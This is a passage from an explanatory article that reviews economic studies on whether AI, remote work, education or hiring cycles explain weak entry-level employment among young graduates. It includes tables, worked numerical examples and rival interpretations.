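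The payroll gap does not measure how many young people AI has put out of work. Suppose 50 young people took less exposed jobs instead of more exposed ones, and nothing else changed. The number of young workers would fall from 570 to 520 in the more exposed occupations and rise from 430 to 480 in the less exposed ones. The gap would be 18%, although all 1,000 people would still have jobs.

Some of the real gap may come from this kind of shift. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample fell by about 2%, while employment of all ages rose by about 6%. Young workers therefore fell about 8% behind the sample as a whole. That loss is real, but it is much smaller than 19% and far smaller than the loss of half of entry-level jobs that Amodei warned about.

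Older workers in the same occupations did not fall behind in this way. The next table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using data from firms with records going back to 2018.

| Age | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth, compared with the least exposed |
|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 percentage points |
| 26–30 | −4.8 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 |
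| 41–49 | +3.1 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 |

Only the estimate for the youngest group is statistically distinguishable from zero. This is some of the study's best evidence, because a collapse in demand for software or accounting should also have put people in their forties out of work. The technology industry's slump does not explain the result either, since excluding computer occupations hardly changes the estimate for the youngest workers and excluding technology firms makes it only slightly smaller.

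### Why 13%, 16% and 19% are not a trend

Earlier versions of the study reported relative declines of 13% and then 16%, but they used a different method, so those figures are not directly comparable with the 19%. The earlier versions compared young workers in more and less exposed occupations within the same firm, after adjusting for changes that affected the whole firm.

If a bank cut all its junior jobs by 10%, whether or not they were exposed to AI, the cuts would not affect the earlier method's estimate, because exposed and unexposed jobs fell by the same proportion. The new figure is not adjusted in this way, so if banks employ mostly people in exposed occupations, their cuts widen the payroll gap.

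| Data up to | Estimate adjusted for firm-wide changes | Payroll gap |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 13% | 15% |
| September 2025 | 16% | Not reported |
| June 2026 | 5% to 7% for the most exposed fifth | 19% |

By a consistent measure, the gap has grown from 15% to 19% in 11 months, but the adjusted estimate has shrunk. When the researchers applied the rules of the August 2025 version to the new data, the decline in the most exposed fifth was less than half as large as before and no longer statistically significant. The decline in the next most exposed fifth was slightly larger than before, at about 12%.

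Brynjolfsson and colleagues had also improved how they match job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing titles, and they report that the adjusted estimates are sensitive to these changes. The simple gap, which is easier to understand, has grown. But the evidence that firms are treating exposed juniors worse than other juniors on the same payroll is weaker than it looked in 2025.

### Less hiring, not more firing

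The payroll gap comes from weaker hiring. Since 2022, the separation rate for young workers in AI-exposed jobs has fallen at least as much as the rate for young people in less exposed work. If companies were dismissing juniors and giving their work to AI, it should have risen. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study that found tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers in California.

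Because the gap comes from hiring, a general slowdown could produce part of it even if AI had no effect. Suppose a consulting firm hires 100 graduates a year at age 22 and employs 400 people aged 22 to 25. If it cuts its intake by a fifth, it will have 320 of them after four years. A warehouse that also has 400 workers in that age group, but hires them at 18, will still have at least 380 after the same cut, because it hired most of them before the cut. Jobs that require a degree tend to be more exposed to AI, so the consulting firm's larger drop could be mistaken for an effect of AI when it was caused by the age at which the firm hires.

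Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet argue that this may explain some of the estimated losses. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that they found advertisements for junior and senior jobs in highly exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. If AI were mainly replacing beginners, junior advertisements should have fallen further than senior ones.

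Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they see a similar divergence in jobs that do not require a degree and among people aged 18 to 21. Differences in the age at which people start work should matter much less in those comparisons, but they may still account for part of the 19%.

### Where AI does the work and where it helps

Exposure scores don't show whether AI replaces workers or helps them, so the payroll study also uses the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches conversations with Claude to occupational tasks. The index classifies a conversation as automation if the person hands over a whole task, such as writing a customer reply, and as complementary use if the person works through a problem with the model.

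Young people's employment fell in the occupations with the highest share of automation, but did not fall similarly where complementary use was common. When the researchers included automation, complementary use and total use in a single calculation, employment among 22-to-25-year-olds grew about ten percentage points less in occupations one standard deviation above the average for automation. The difference was under four points among people aged 26 to 30 and close to zero among those over 40. Employment among workers over 40 grew slightly faster where complementary use was higher.

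This is the study's most direct evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason for a general hiring slump to follow how people use a chatbot. But the data cover one company's product, and its users don't necessarily decide how many graduates to hire. A task that is easy to hand to Claude may also be easy to send abroad or automate with older software.

The decline was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% there. These states may differ from the others in many ways, including how much they depend on technology companies.

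Base pay has hardly diverged, and among new hires aged 22 to 25, starting pay after inflation shows no obvious relationship with AI exposure. Weaker demand could reduce the number of jobs well before it reduced pay, because salaries adjust slowly. The records also leave out bonuses, overtime and company shares, so they may not show some changes in pay.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present all these results as descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national survey data than in ADP's records.

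### Companies that adopt AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger compared US firms that have adopted AI with firms that have not. Their data, from LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements, cover about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms from 2015 to 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These were only 3.7% of the firms but accounted for about 16% of employment in the data.

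Junior employment at the two groups of firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at the firms that adopted AI, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment did not diverge in this way. The researchers found much the same result when they compared juniors with seniors inside each firm, which rules out a company-wide decline as the cause.

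Most of the fall in junior employment at firms adopting AI came from slower hiring, as in the payroll study. Juniors at these firms were less likely to leave than before. The fall was largest among graduates of mid-ranking universities and smaller among those from the most and least prestigious ones.

The method probably misses many firms whose staff use AI without any formal project. If some of these firms also hired fewer juniors, the comparison would understate the effect. The comparison could also overstate the effect, because adopters are much larger than other firms and may have had other reasons to change whom they hire. Hosseini and Lichtinger checked whether juniors at adopting firms were more sensitive to interest rates and found no evidence that they were.

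Junior employment began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, only months after ChatGPT appeared. That is early for AI to be the cause, since few companies could have reorganized their work around it by then. The Census Bureau study *You're (not) Hired* has the same timing problem. In the government records it uses, hiring of young people in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, measured state by state, dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release. Employment there fell by 12% over the next ten quarters, while it was stable in less exposed industries.

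By early 2025 the hiring rate in the Census data had largely recovered, but the rate can recover even when fewer young people are being hired, if the industry employs fewer of them. An industry that employs 1,000 young people and hires 400 a year has a hiring rate of 40%. If it shrinks to 880 young workers and hires 352, the rate is still 40%, although 48 fewer people a year are getting jobs.

One explanation for the early drop is that companies were reacting to what they expected AI to do. A firm that thinks it may not need junior analysts in three years has a reason to hire fewer now, because letting them go later would be costly. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest this, and Klein Teeselink thinks uncertainty about future staffing could explain the British results too. In that case, some of the lost hiring could return if AI turns out to be less useful than companies expected.

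Much of the early drop may have had nothing to do with AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says that, with the fullest set of adjustments, the decline in exposed occupations became statistically significant only in 2024. It attributes the earlier declines mainly to other causes. The later date makes the payroll study's case for AI more plausible, since companies had more time to adopt the technology, but it weakens the case for AI in any study that finds its main effect in early 2023.

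### Britain, Denmark and South Korea

In a British study, Klein Teeselink scored each company by the average AI exposure of its workers' occupations. More and less exposed companies had similar trends until ChatGPT appeared, then gradually diverged. Egan reports in *Generative AI*, an article on the Bank of England's staff blog, that the study found employment at highly exposed companies fell by 4.5%, almost entirely in junior roles, and that these companies became 16 percentage points less likely to advertise new jobs.

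Unlike the payroll study, this one found that pay had also fallen. The effects were concentrated in well-paid occupations and industries. In low-wage work, companies with high and low AI exposure continued to behave alike.

Egan found that new British job postings in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by almost 40% since mid-2022, more than twice the fall in the least exposed fifth. Henseke and colleagues found that postings in exposed occupations were only 5.5% below the level implied by earlier trends by mid-2025. The two figures measure different things, since Egan's includes the whole decline in hiring since 2022, whatever caused it. Egan warns that exposed occupations may simply be more sensitive to a weak economy.

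The clearest challenge to the idea that AI has already changed employment comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in late 2023 and 2024, then linked their answers to government records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time on average but had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations. The estimates rule out effects larger than 1%.

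Humlum and Vestergaard could observe who used AI, an advantage over studies that infer it from occupation, but they surveyed people who already had jobs. If a Danish bank had hired eight trainees instead of ten, those eight might still have worked the same hours for the same pay as trainees in previous years. The Danish results are therefore good evidence that chatbots had not yet harmed existing staff, but weaker evidence about people looking for their first job.

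South Korea is the most dramatic example of a closed entry route. Large companies there used to recruit new software engineers in annual groups, but leading technology firms now hire experienced people as needed instead. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports that advertisements for IT jobs fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and that only 4.4% of them were entry-level.

The Bank of Korea describes the shift as a technological change that favors senior workers. It argues that because wages adjust slowly, the change mostly hurts newcomers rather than existing staff. However, the 43% fall is in all job advertisements, including those for experienced workers, and the 4.4% share is hard to interpret without a figure for earlier years. Companies may also have dropped annual recruitment because they wanted more flexibility or had hired too many people during the pandemic.

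### What employers and job advertisements show

In August 2026, the New York Fed surveyed firms in New York and northern New Jersey about their use of AI. It found that 61% of service firms used AI, up from 40% a year earlier. The following table, based on Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), shows how service firms that used AI had changed their workforces because of it.

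| Response to AI | Share of service firms using AI |
|---|---|
| Retrained workers | Just over a third |
| Hired fewer people than they otherwise would have | About 15% |
| Hired more people | About 13% |
| Laid workers off | 4% |

Reduced hiring was almost four times as common as layoffs, which agrees with the payroll and résumé studies. Similar shares of firms were hiring more and hiring fewer, but the effects may not cancel out because the survey counts firms, not jobs. A bank that recruits 50 fewer graduates counts the same as an agency that adds one AI specialist. New graduates would also gain little if the extra jobs went to experienced people, and the survey does not separate junior hires from the rest.

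American job advertisements show less evidence of an AI effect than British ones. In May 2026 economists at the New York Fed compared postings since late 2022 in occupations more and less exposed to AI. They found a general slowdown but little sign of a separate decline caused by AI, according to Liberty Street Economics. That spring, openings for software engineers on the job site Indeed were up more than 18% from a year earlier, while all openings were down 4.3%, Axios reported.

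A recovery in advertisements for software engineers could still leave graduates no better off, because those jobs may require five years' experience. Studies of total employment can also miss job losses among junior workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites research from Yale's Budget Lab that found little relationship between AI exposure and changes in employment across the workforce. This does not contradict the payroll study, which also found no widespread job losses. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of employment in the Stanford data, so a sharp fall in employment among exposed juniors barely affects the total.

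### AI has improved faster than the evidence

Most of this research describes the effects of AI systems that are now out of date. Humlum and Vestergaard's surveys ended in 2024, the résumé data stop in 2025, and Oxford Economics' January briefing uses figures from 2025. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In March 2025 that length was about an hour.

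METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that by November 2026 the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of mostly software problems. That limit was doubling about every 3.6 months. An hour is enough to fix a small error in a program, while 27 hours is more than three working days and could cover much of what a junior developer does in a week.

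The Danish finding that chatbots saved people 3% of their time is therefore a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026. But employers have changed their workforces much more slowly than the technology has improved. At METR's pace, the length of task that AI could handle would have grown about eightfold between July 2025 and June 2026, while the payroll gap grew from 15% to 19%. Among New York area service firms that used AI in August 2026, the typical firm reported that only 17% of its workers used it.

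## Remote work as a rival explanation

Emanuel (2026), in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, a June New York Fed blog post written with fellow economists Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais, estimated that remote work explains 64% of the recent rise in young graduates' unemployment. Their explanation, which requires neither AI nor a surplus of degrees, is that beginners are harder to train at a distance, so employers fill remote teams with experienced people.

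### Why distance makes beginners less attractive

A company that hires a graduate is partly paying for the experienced worker that the graduate will become. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, express this as a formula, simplified here:

V_J = (g + λ × V_S) / (r + λ + δ)

- **V_J** is what a junior is worth to the company over the years, and **V_S** is what a senior is worth.
- **g** is what the junior adds each year, after subtracting pay and the senior staff's time spent on supervision.
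- **λ** (lambda) is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors.
- **r** is the rate at which the company discounts future gains.
- **δ** (delta) is the yearly rate at which juniors leave.

Suppose a senior is worth $100,000, a junior adds $5,000 a year, λ is 0.25, r is 0.05 and δ is 0.20. The junior is then worth $60,000. If remote work slows learning so that λ falls to 0.20, and extra supervision costs $4,000 a year, the junior's value falls to about $47,000.

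In the model, companies hire more of whichever group is worth more. If juniors and seniors cost the same to recruit, the junior share of new hires in this example falls from 37.5% to about 32%, even though the company has not automated anything.

### Evidence from one company

*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023, revised June 2026) studied software engineers at a Fortune 500 online retailer. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together and others were split between two buildings ten minutes apart. When the offices closed, only the teams that had sat together lost that proximity, so the researchers could compare how feedback changed in the two groups.

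Engineers at this company must have colleagues review their code before it goes live. Before the switch to remote work, those who sat with their team received 23.9% more comments per program than those on split teams. Most of that advantage disappeared once everyone worked from home, and the researchers estimate that sitting apart cut feedback by 18.3%. Engineers under 29 lost the most feedback, while the effect on older engineers was small and not statistically significant.

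Experienced engineers, however, wrote more code once they no longer sat near their colleagues. Remote work can therefore raise a company's output today but leave it with less skilled staff later.

The company's hiring changed in the way the theory predicts. More than half of its new engineers were under 29 before the offices closed and after they reopened, compared with less than a third during the closure. When the offices were open, new hires at headquarters were seven to ten years younger than those joining distributed teams. This comparison is useful because both groups were hired in the same job market.

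The evidence on feedback is stronger than the evidence on hiring. Young engineers may have been keener to apply for office jobs, which can't be ruled out from the ages of the people hired. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that differences in who applied could contribute.

Findings about one retailer's software engineers also may not apply to other jobs or firms. Code review leaves a written record of feedback, whereas a junior consultant may learn mostly by watching client meetings. Remote work could harm the consultant's learning more, or less if the firm has a good training program. The retailer also had a stricter return-to-office policy than other technology companies, according to Emanuel.

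### How the researchers reached 64%

To see whether the pattern extended beyond one company, the researchers used the Current Population Survey. They separated "remotable" occupations, which people can do from home, such as software engineering, from those they can't, such as nursing. They compared graduates under 29 with older graduates in both kinds of work, before the pandemic (2017–2019) and after its peak (2022–2024).

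| Step in the calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Change in young graduates' unemployment in remotable jobs | +0.88 points |
| Change in older graduates' unemployment in remotable jobs | −0.11 points |
| Extra rise for young graduates in remotable jobs, after comparison with non-remotable jobs | 0.65 points |
| Share of young graduates in remotable jobs | 61% |
| Implied rise across all young graduates (0.65 × 61%) | 0.40 points |
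| Actual rise across all young graduates | 0.63 points |
| Share that remote work would explain | 64% |

The important row is the third, which subtracts changes that affected workers of all ages in remotable jobs, such as a slump in office work, and changes that affected young graduates in all kinds of work. The calculation then assumes remote work caused the rest. But a collapse in junior hiring at technology companies would produce the same result, because most of their jobs are remotable.

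AI could produce the same pattern, so the researchers adjusted for each occupation's AI exposure. The result for graduates still held. The effects of remote work and AI were harder to separate among everyone under 29, with or without a degree. In that group, the adjustment reduced the extra rise in unemployment in jobs that can be done remotely from 0.61 to 0.41 points, and the smaller estimate was only marginally significant.

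The estimate of 0.65 points is also imprecise. Its p-value of 0.029 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 1.23 points. If the other figures in the table are unchanged, remote work's share of the rise could be from about 6% to 120%. Young graduates in remotable jobs seem to have fared unusually badly, but the data do not establish that remote work explains about two-thirds of the rise.

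The calculation has a further weakness, particularly for new graduates, because the researchers know an unemployed person's occupation only if that person has worked recently. They therefore have to assume that remote work affected first-time job seekers in much the same way as those with recent jobs.

The 64% also applies to a fairly small increase that ended in 2024. According to a column on the news site interest.co.nz, the same researchers calculate that the unemployment rate among graduates under 29 was 1.3 percentage points higher in 2025 than in 2019. If remote work was still adding 0.4 points, it would explain only about 31% of that rise. Remote work increased sharply in 2020 and has stayed common, so it does not obviously explain why graduates' unemployment kept rising years later.

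The research better explains why young graduates have lost ground to non-graduates their age. Only 22% of young people without degrees work in jobs that can be done remotely, compared with 61% of graduates. Unemployment rose by 0.78 percentage points more among young graduates than among young non-graduates, and accounting for remote work reduces that difference to 0.53 points. Remote work could therefore explain about a third of the difference.

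### Separating remote work from AI

Lambert and Schindler asked whether studies of AI exposure had been measuring the effects of remote work. They used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. By 2025 the junior share of new hires was roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries.

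The jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. Across 683 occupations, the rankings for AI exposure and remote work had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Software developers are near the top of both and janitors near the bottom, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of AI from that of remote work. The useful cases are occupations that rank high on only one, such as therapists, who can often work remotely but have relatively low AI exposure, and bank tellers, who have relatively high AI exposure but can't often work remotely.

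The table shows how much further the junior share of new hires fell in occupations one standard deviation more exposed to remote work or AI.

| | Each examined separately | Both examined together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-work exposure | −1.69 points | −1.42 points |
| AI exposure | −1.34 points | −0.41 points |

AI exposure looks almost as important as remote work when the two are examined separately, but its estimated effect falls by about 70% when they are examined together. A comparison within firms gave a similar result. In Britain, however, AI exposure still predicted a significant fall in the junior share in one of the two comparisons after accounting for remote work.

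One objection is that AI exposure scores are poor measures of how companies use AI, so a real effect of AI could show up as an effect of remote work. Lambert and Schindler tested this by simulating data in which AI caused the whole decline, then adding random errors to the AI scores. Even when the scores contained as much error as real information, the simulations wrongly favored remote work less than 5% of the time.

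That is reassuring about random errors, but the scores could still be systematically wrong. They rate what AI could do, and companies may adopt it first in jobs where staff already work through shared documents and online systems. The remote-work measure might then predict actual AI use better than the AI score does.

Lambert and Schindler also found that companies that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted toward experienced hires by about one percentage point more than similar companies that did not. They had no equally broad data on which companies had adopted AI, so they could not test AI the same way. They do not rule out strong effects of AI on the job market, and their findings concern only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

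### The Stanford reply

Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their own payroll study, which had found young people's employment falling behind in AI-exposed occupations. Their estimate for the most exposed fifth of occupations barely changed.

| Payroll sample | Without remote-work control | With remote-work control |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with records since 2018 | −0.179 | −0.152 |
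| Firms with records since 2021 | −0.193 | −0.185 |

In the sample that starts in 2018, accounting for remote work reduces the gap in young workers' employment growth from 17.9 to 15.2 percentage points, so remote work explains only about 15% of the gap. The researchers also found that AI-exposed occupations did worse than less exposed ones even among jobs that people cannot do from home, where remote work should have little direct effect.

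They then copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, using the junior share of new hires instead of total employment. AI exposure still predicted a decline. The statistical method is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement, and the two main remaining candidates are the records and the definition of a junior worker.

Lambert and Schindler's hiring records come mostly from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not keep up to date. The payroll records show whom companies paid, but only in the United States.

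The two teams also define "junior" differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age, while Lambert and Schindler use a seniority label that a data company assigns from job titles and work histories. Lambert and Schindler's definition may therefore include a 40-year-old who changes careers and takes an entry-level job, and exclude a 25-year-old with a senior title.

Suppose a company hires 100 people, 30 of them recent graduates with the title "junior analyst". The next year it hires the same mix but calls ten of the graduates "analyst". If the data company no longer labels those ten as junior, the junior share falls from 30% to 20%, although just as many young people have found jobs. Changes in titles could therefore make the two measures diverge, but nobody has shown that they caused the disagreement.

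The Stanford test is the more direct check on whether remote work explains the payroll gap because it uses the same records in which the gap appeared. Lambert and Schindler have better evidence on how hiring changed across several countries. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), a later paper that reviews both studies, treats the extent of AI's effect on demand for junior workers as unresolved.

The two explanations may also be connected. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that the pandemic broke junior jobs into separate tasks that software could handle. For example, a company that began assigning work through written tickets in 2020 might later find it easy to send some of them to an AI model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research finding that firms with remote work were more likely to adopt AI later. If remote work led to AI adoption,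 adjusting for remote work would remove part of AI's real effect, and no calculation could cleanly separate the effects of the two.

### What remote work would mean for Oxford Economics

The timing partly supports the firm's doubts about AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) used unemployment insurance records to show that the risk of unemployment in AI-exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Remote work was already widespread by then. But interest rates also began to rise that March, so the timing does not establish remote work as the cause.

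If remote work is the main reason for young graduates' difficulties, that does not support the oversupply explanation. A general surplus of graduates should hurt young people in non-remotable jobs, such as mechanical engineering, as well as those in remotable jobs, such as software engineering. But in non-remotable jobs, young graduates' unemployment returned to its usual level relative to older graduates' soon after 2020. A surplus confined to computing could still fit this pattern, because most computing jobs are remotable.

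The remote work explanation also fits poorly with Oxford Economics' view that the problem is cyclical. Lambert and Schindler cite research finding that the average worker would give up about 8% of pay for the option to work from home, and they think a return to pre-pandemic arrangements is unlikely. An economic recovery would create more openings, but employers with remote teams would still have a reason to prefer experienced applicants.

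Remote work could be a lasting cause of weak entry-level hiring without being a permanent one. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* says the challenge appears "organisational rather than technological", and that employers could respond by redesigning hybrid work around training and mentoring. Asking people to come in a few days a week may not be enough. At the retailer that Emanuel and colleagues studied, having just one distant teammate reduced feedback among colleagues who still sat together, because the whole team moved its meetings online.

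## Separating AI from problems all graduates share

AI exposure overlaps with education as well as with remote work. Most occupations where AI can do much of the work employ many graduates. Anything that hurts graduates in general, such as an oversupply of them or a slump in office hiring, can therefore look like an effect of AI.

Suppose that young people's employment falls by 15% in every occupation that requires a degree, for reasons unrelated to AI, and stays the same in all others. If degree-requiring occupations provide 80% of young people's jobs in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations and none in the least exposed fifth, young people's employment falls by 12% in the most exposed fifth and stays the same in the least exposed. A researcher comparing the two groups would find a gap of 12 percentage points that AI did not cause.

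Jobs exposed to AI overlap strongly with jobs held by graduates. In their payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in every occupation in the least exposed fifth, at most 35% of workers have a degree.

### The education control

To deal with this, the researchers used an education control, which compares occupations with similar shares of college graduates. They took the shares from the 2017 American Community Survey, a large yearly Census Bureau survey of households. The table compares growth in young people's employment between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. A value of −0.179 means employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth. The 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

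| Payroll sample | Without education control | With education control |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with records since 2018 | −0.179 (−0.250 to −0.108) | −0.091 (−0.195 to +0.013) |
| Firms with records since 2021 | −0.193 (−0.258 to −0.128) | −0.059 (−0.206 to +0.088) |

The control removes about half of the gap in the first sample and more than two-thirds in the second, the sample behind the 19% payroll gap. The estimate of −0.091 is significant only at the looser 10% level, and −0.059 is not significant. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work moves the two estimates only slightly closer to zero, to −0.080 and −0.051.

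The confidence interval for the second sample includes both zero and the original −0.193, so the result does not rule out an effect of AI. Education could explain the whole gap or none of it. The estimate is imprecise because few occupations have similar shares of graduates but very different AI exposure. Accountants, for example, have no comparable occupation in the least exposed fifth. The closest graduate jobs with lower exposure include schoolteaching and physical therapy, which differ from accounting in many other ways.

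One reading is that education is a proxy for a cause other than AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention the pandemic, which disrupted the education of people who have recently started work. If recent graduates learned less than earlier ones, employers might hire fewer of them for any job that requires a degree. The researchers also cite earlier work by one of them, Chandar, which found that graduates' pay advantage has grown more slowly in recent decades partly because their average skills have declined. On this reading, the smaller estimate is closer to AI's effect.

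The other reading is that education is part of how AI affects jobs. Colleges mostly teach codified knowledge, which language models are good at supplying, so an occupation's share of graduates may be a second measure of its exposure to AI. Controlling for that share would then remove some of the effect the researchers are trying to measure, and the larger estimate, made without the control, would be better.

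Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range, from about 9 to 18 points in the longer sample. But AI's true effect could be smaller than 9 points if something unrelated to education has also hurt exposed occupations.

Among people over 30, employment growth did not differ significantly between the most and least exposed fifths, with or without the education control. If employers wanted fewer graduates of every age, a gap should have appeared in this group too. Disrupted schooling, slow hiring and remote work are rival explanations that fit these results better, because they mainly affect people at the start of their careers.

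### Occupations with few graduates

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked separately at occupations where at least 70% of workers have a degree and those where at most 30% do.

In occupations with many graduates, young people's employment has fallen overall, and the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI is much smaller than in the main results. This is the study's best evidence of a problem that all new graduates share. If AI were the only cause, young people in the less exposed graduate jobs should have done clearly better than those in the more exposed ones.

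In occupations with few graduates, by contrast, young people's employment has grown overall but fallen in the jobs most exposed to AI. A surplus of graduates or poor college teaching cannot easily explain this decline, because these jobs, such as receptionist or bank teller, seldom require a degree. If anything, graduates who cannot find the jobs they trained for should add to the number of young people doing such work.

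Older technology is a more plausible alternative explanation in these occupations. Online banking, for example, was reducing the need for tellers long before ChatGPT. The divergence also extends to workers up to age 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this as a sign that experience protects people less in jobs that do not require a degree, but a general decline in an occupation could produce the same pattern.

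Neither explanation is enough by itself, because AI does not obviously explain the weakness in graduate jobs less exposed to it, and a problem confined to graduates does not explain the divergence among jobs that few graduates do.

### The quantity test

The number of people in work is a more direct test of oversupply. In the supply-and-demand model, extra graduates do not by themselves reduce the number employers hire.

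Young people's employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. The decline was widespread, with young people's employment rising in only about 30% of occupations in the most exposed fifth, compared with about 60% in the least exposed fifth. Oversupply alone should have left employment in exposed graduate jobs level or higher, so it does not fit these figures.

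An important limit of the test is that payroll records list people's jobs but not their degrees. The most exposed fifth includes customer service representatives and office clerks but not nurses or schoolteachers. The 11% fall therefore doesn't measure the change in graduate employment, which could have risen if enough graduates took less exposed jobs. A proper test would need records that combine each person's degree, occupation and employer.

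Smaller graduating classes also complicate the test. American colleges awarded 4.9% fewer bachelor's degrees in 2022–23 than in 2020–21, so some of the fall in young people's employment may reflect a smaller supply of new graduates. But a smaller supply should have made it easier for each graduate to find work, and instead their unemployment rate rose. The fall in employment together with the rise in unemployment suggests that demand for young graduates weakened.

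That still doesn't explain why demand weakened, because a hiring slump, remote work and AI would each reduce the number of young people in exposed jobs.

### Whether the decline began before ChatGPT

Timing might help separate AI's effect from other causes, since AI cannot have caused a decline that began before companies could use it. Frank and colleagues make this argument in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. For each month from January 2015 to October 2025, they estimated the chance that a worker in a given occupation and state was claiming unemployment benefits.

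This risk is usually 20% to 80% lower in highly exposed occupations than in unexposed ones such as construction. The gap began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. In the most exposed occupations, the risk leveled off after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when an AI effect should have made it rise faster.

GitHub Copilot, an earlier AI tool that suggests code as programmers type, is unlikely to explain the early rise. It became publicly available in June 2022, but the risk also rose early among office staff and engineers, who had little use for it.

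Benefit claims are a poor guide to new graduates, however, because people who have never had a job usually cannot claim. Frank and colleagues therefore also studied the first jobs of graduates with LinkedIn profiles. They measured how well each graduating class was doing at getting highly exposed jobs:

G = 100 × (e − a) / a

- **G** is the class's advantage or shortfall in highly exposed jobs, in percent.
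- **e** is the class's share of the highly exposed jobs that people started in a given month.
- **a** is its share of all the jobs that people started in that month.

If a class accounts for 20% of all new jobs but 22% of the highly exposed ones, G is +10. The classes of 2013 to 2020 all had a positive G in the first four months after graduation, but it faded by about the sixth month. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did significantly worse than earlier classes at the same stage, and their shortfall began before ChatGPT's release.

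These classes also fell short in well-paid jobs, and the pattern across pay levels was, if anything, clearer than that across AI exposure. Frank and colleagues conclude that the problem was broad. They interpret the payroll study's education control the same way, because a problem across the whole market for new graduates would make the AI gap shrink once researchers account for education.

David Deming, an economist at Harvard, also doubts that AI started the decline. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), he says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release and thinks remote work is a more likely cause.

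Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT. They argue that the earlier divergence was mostly the end of a pandemic boom. Office work continued in 2020 while many other workplaces closed, so young people's employment in exposed jobs rose compared with the rest. The table shows how this relative employment compared with its 2018–2019 level.

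| Date | Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | About 13 points above its 2018–2019 level |
| November 2022 | Roughly at its 2018–2019 level |
| June 2026 | About 17 points below its 2018–2019 level |

On these figures, the decline before ChatGPT brought jobs exposed to AI back to normal. If the end of the boom were the only cause, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years.

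Overhiring could in principle later push employment among 22-to-25-year-olds below its normal level. A company that hired too many juniors in 2021 might hire very few for several years, while its existing juniors aged out of that group. But those workers should then have raised employment among 26-to-30-year-olds in exposed jobs. Employment in that older group instead grew 4.8 points less in the most exposed fifth of jobs than in the least exposed fifth, although the difference is not statistically significant.

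The early start is therefore good evidence that something other than AI began the deterioration, but weaker evidence about what kept it going. Interest rates or the end of the boom could have started a decline that AI later prolonged. Frank and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's release abruptly raised public awareness, while the underlying models had been improving steadily. This makes the release date a poor dividing line for testing whether AI had an effect.

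Employers could also have cut junior hiring early because they expected AI to improve. Frank and colleagues cite a randomized experiment that casts some doubt on this. Employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans. The experiment measured stated plans, which may differ from what companies do when budgets are tight.

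Some of Frank and colleagues' other results are more consistent with an effect from AI. Before ChatGPT's release, graduates whose first jobs were highly exposed to AI earned more than otherwise similar graduates, and that premium shrank by about 70% after the release. These salaries are model estimates, not actual pay. In a few states, including California and Washington, unemployment risk in computer and mathematical occupations rose after the release, so the timing there does not rule out AI as a cause.

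However, graduates whose courses covered more of the tasks that AI can do had shorter job searches after ChatGPT's release. This suggests that AI did not make those skills worthless, but the course descriptions date from 2017 or earlier and the estimated effects are small.

### Interest rates

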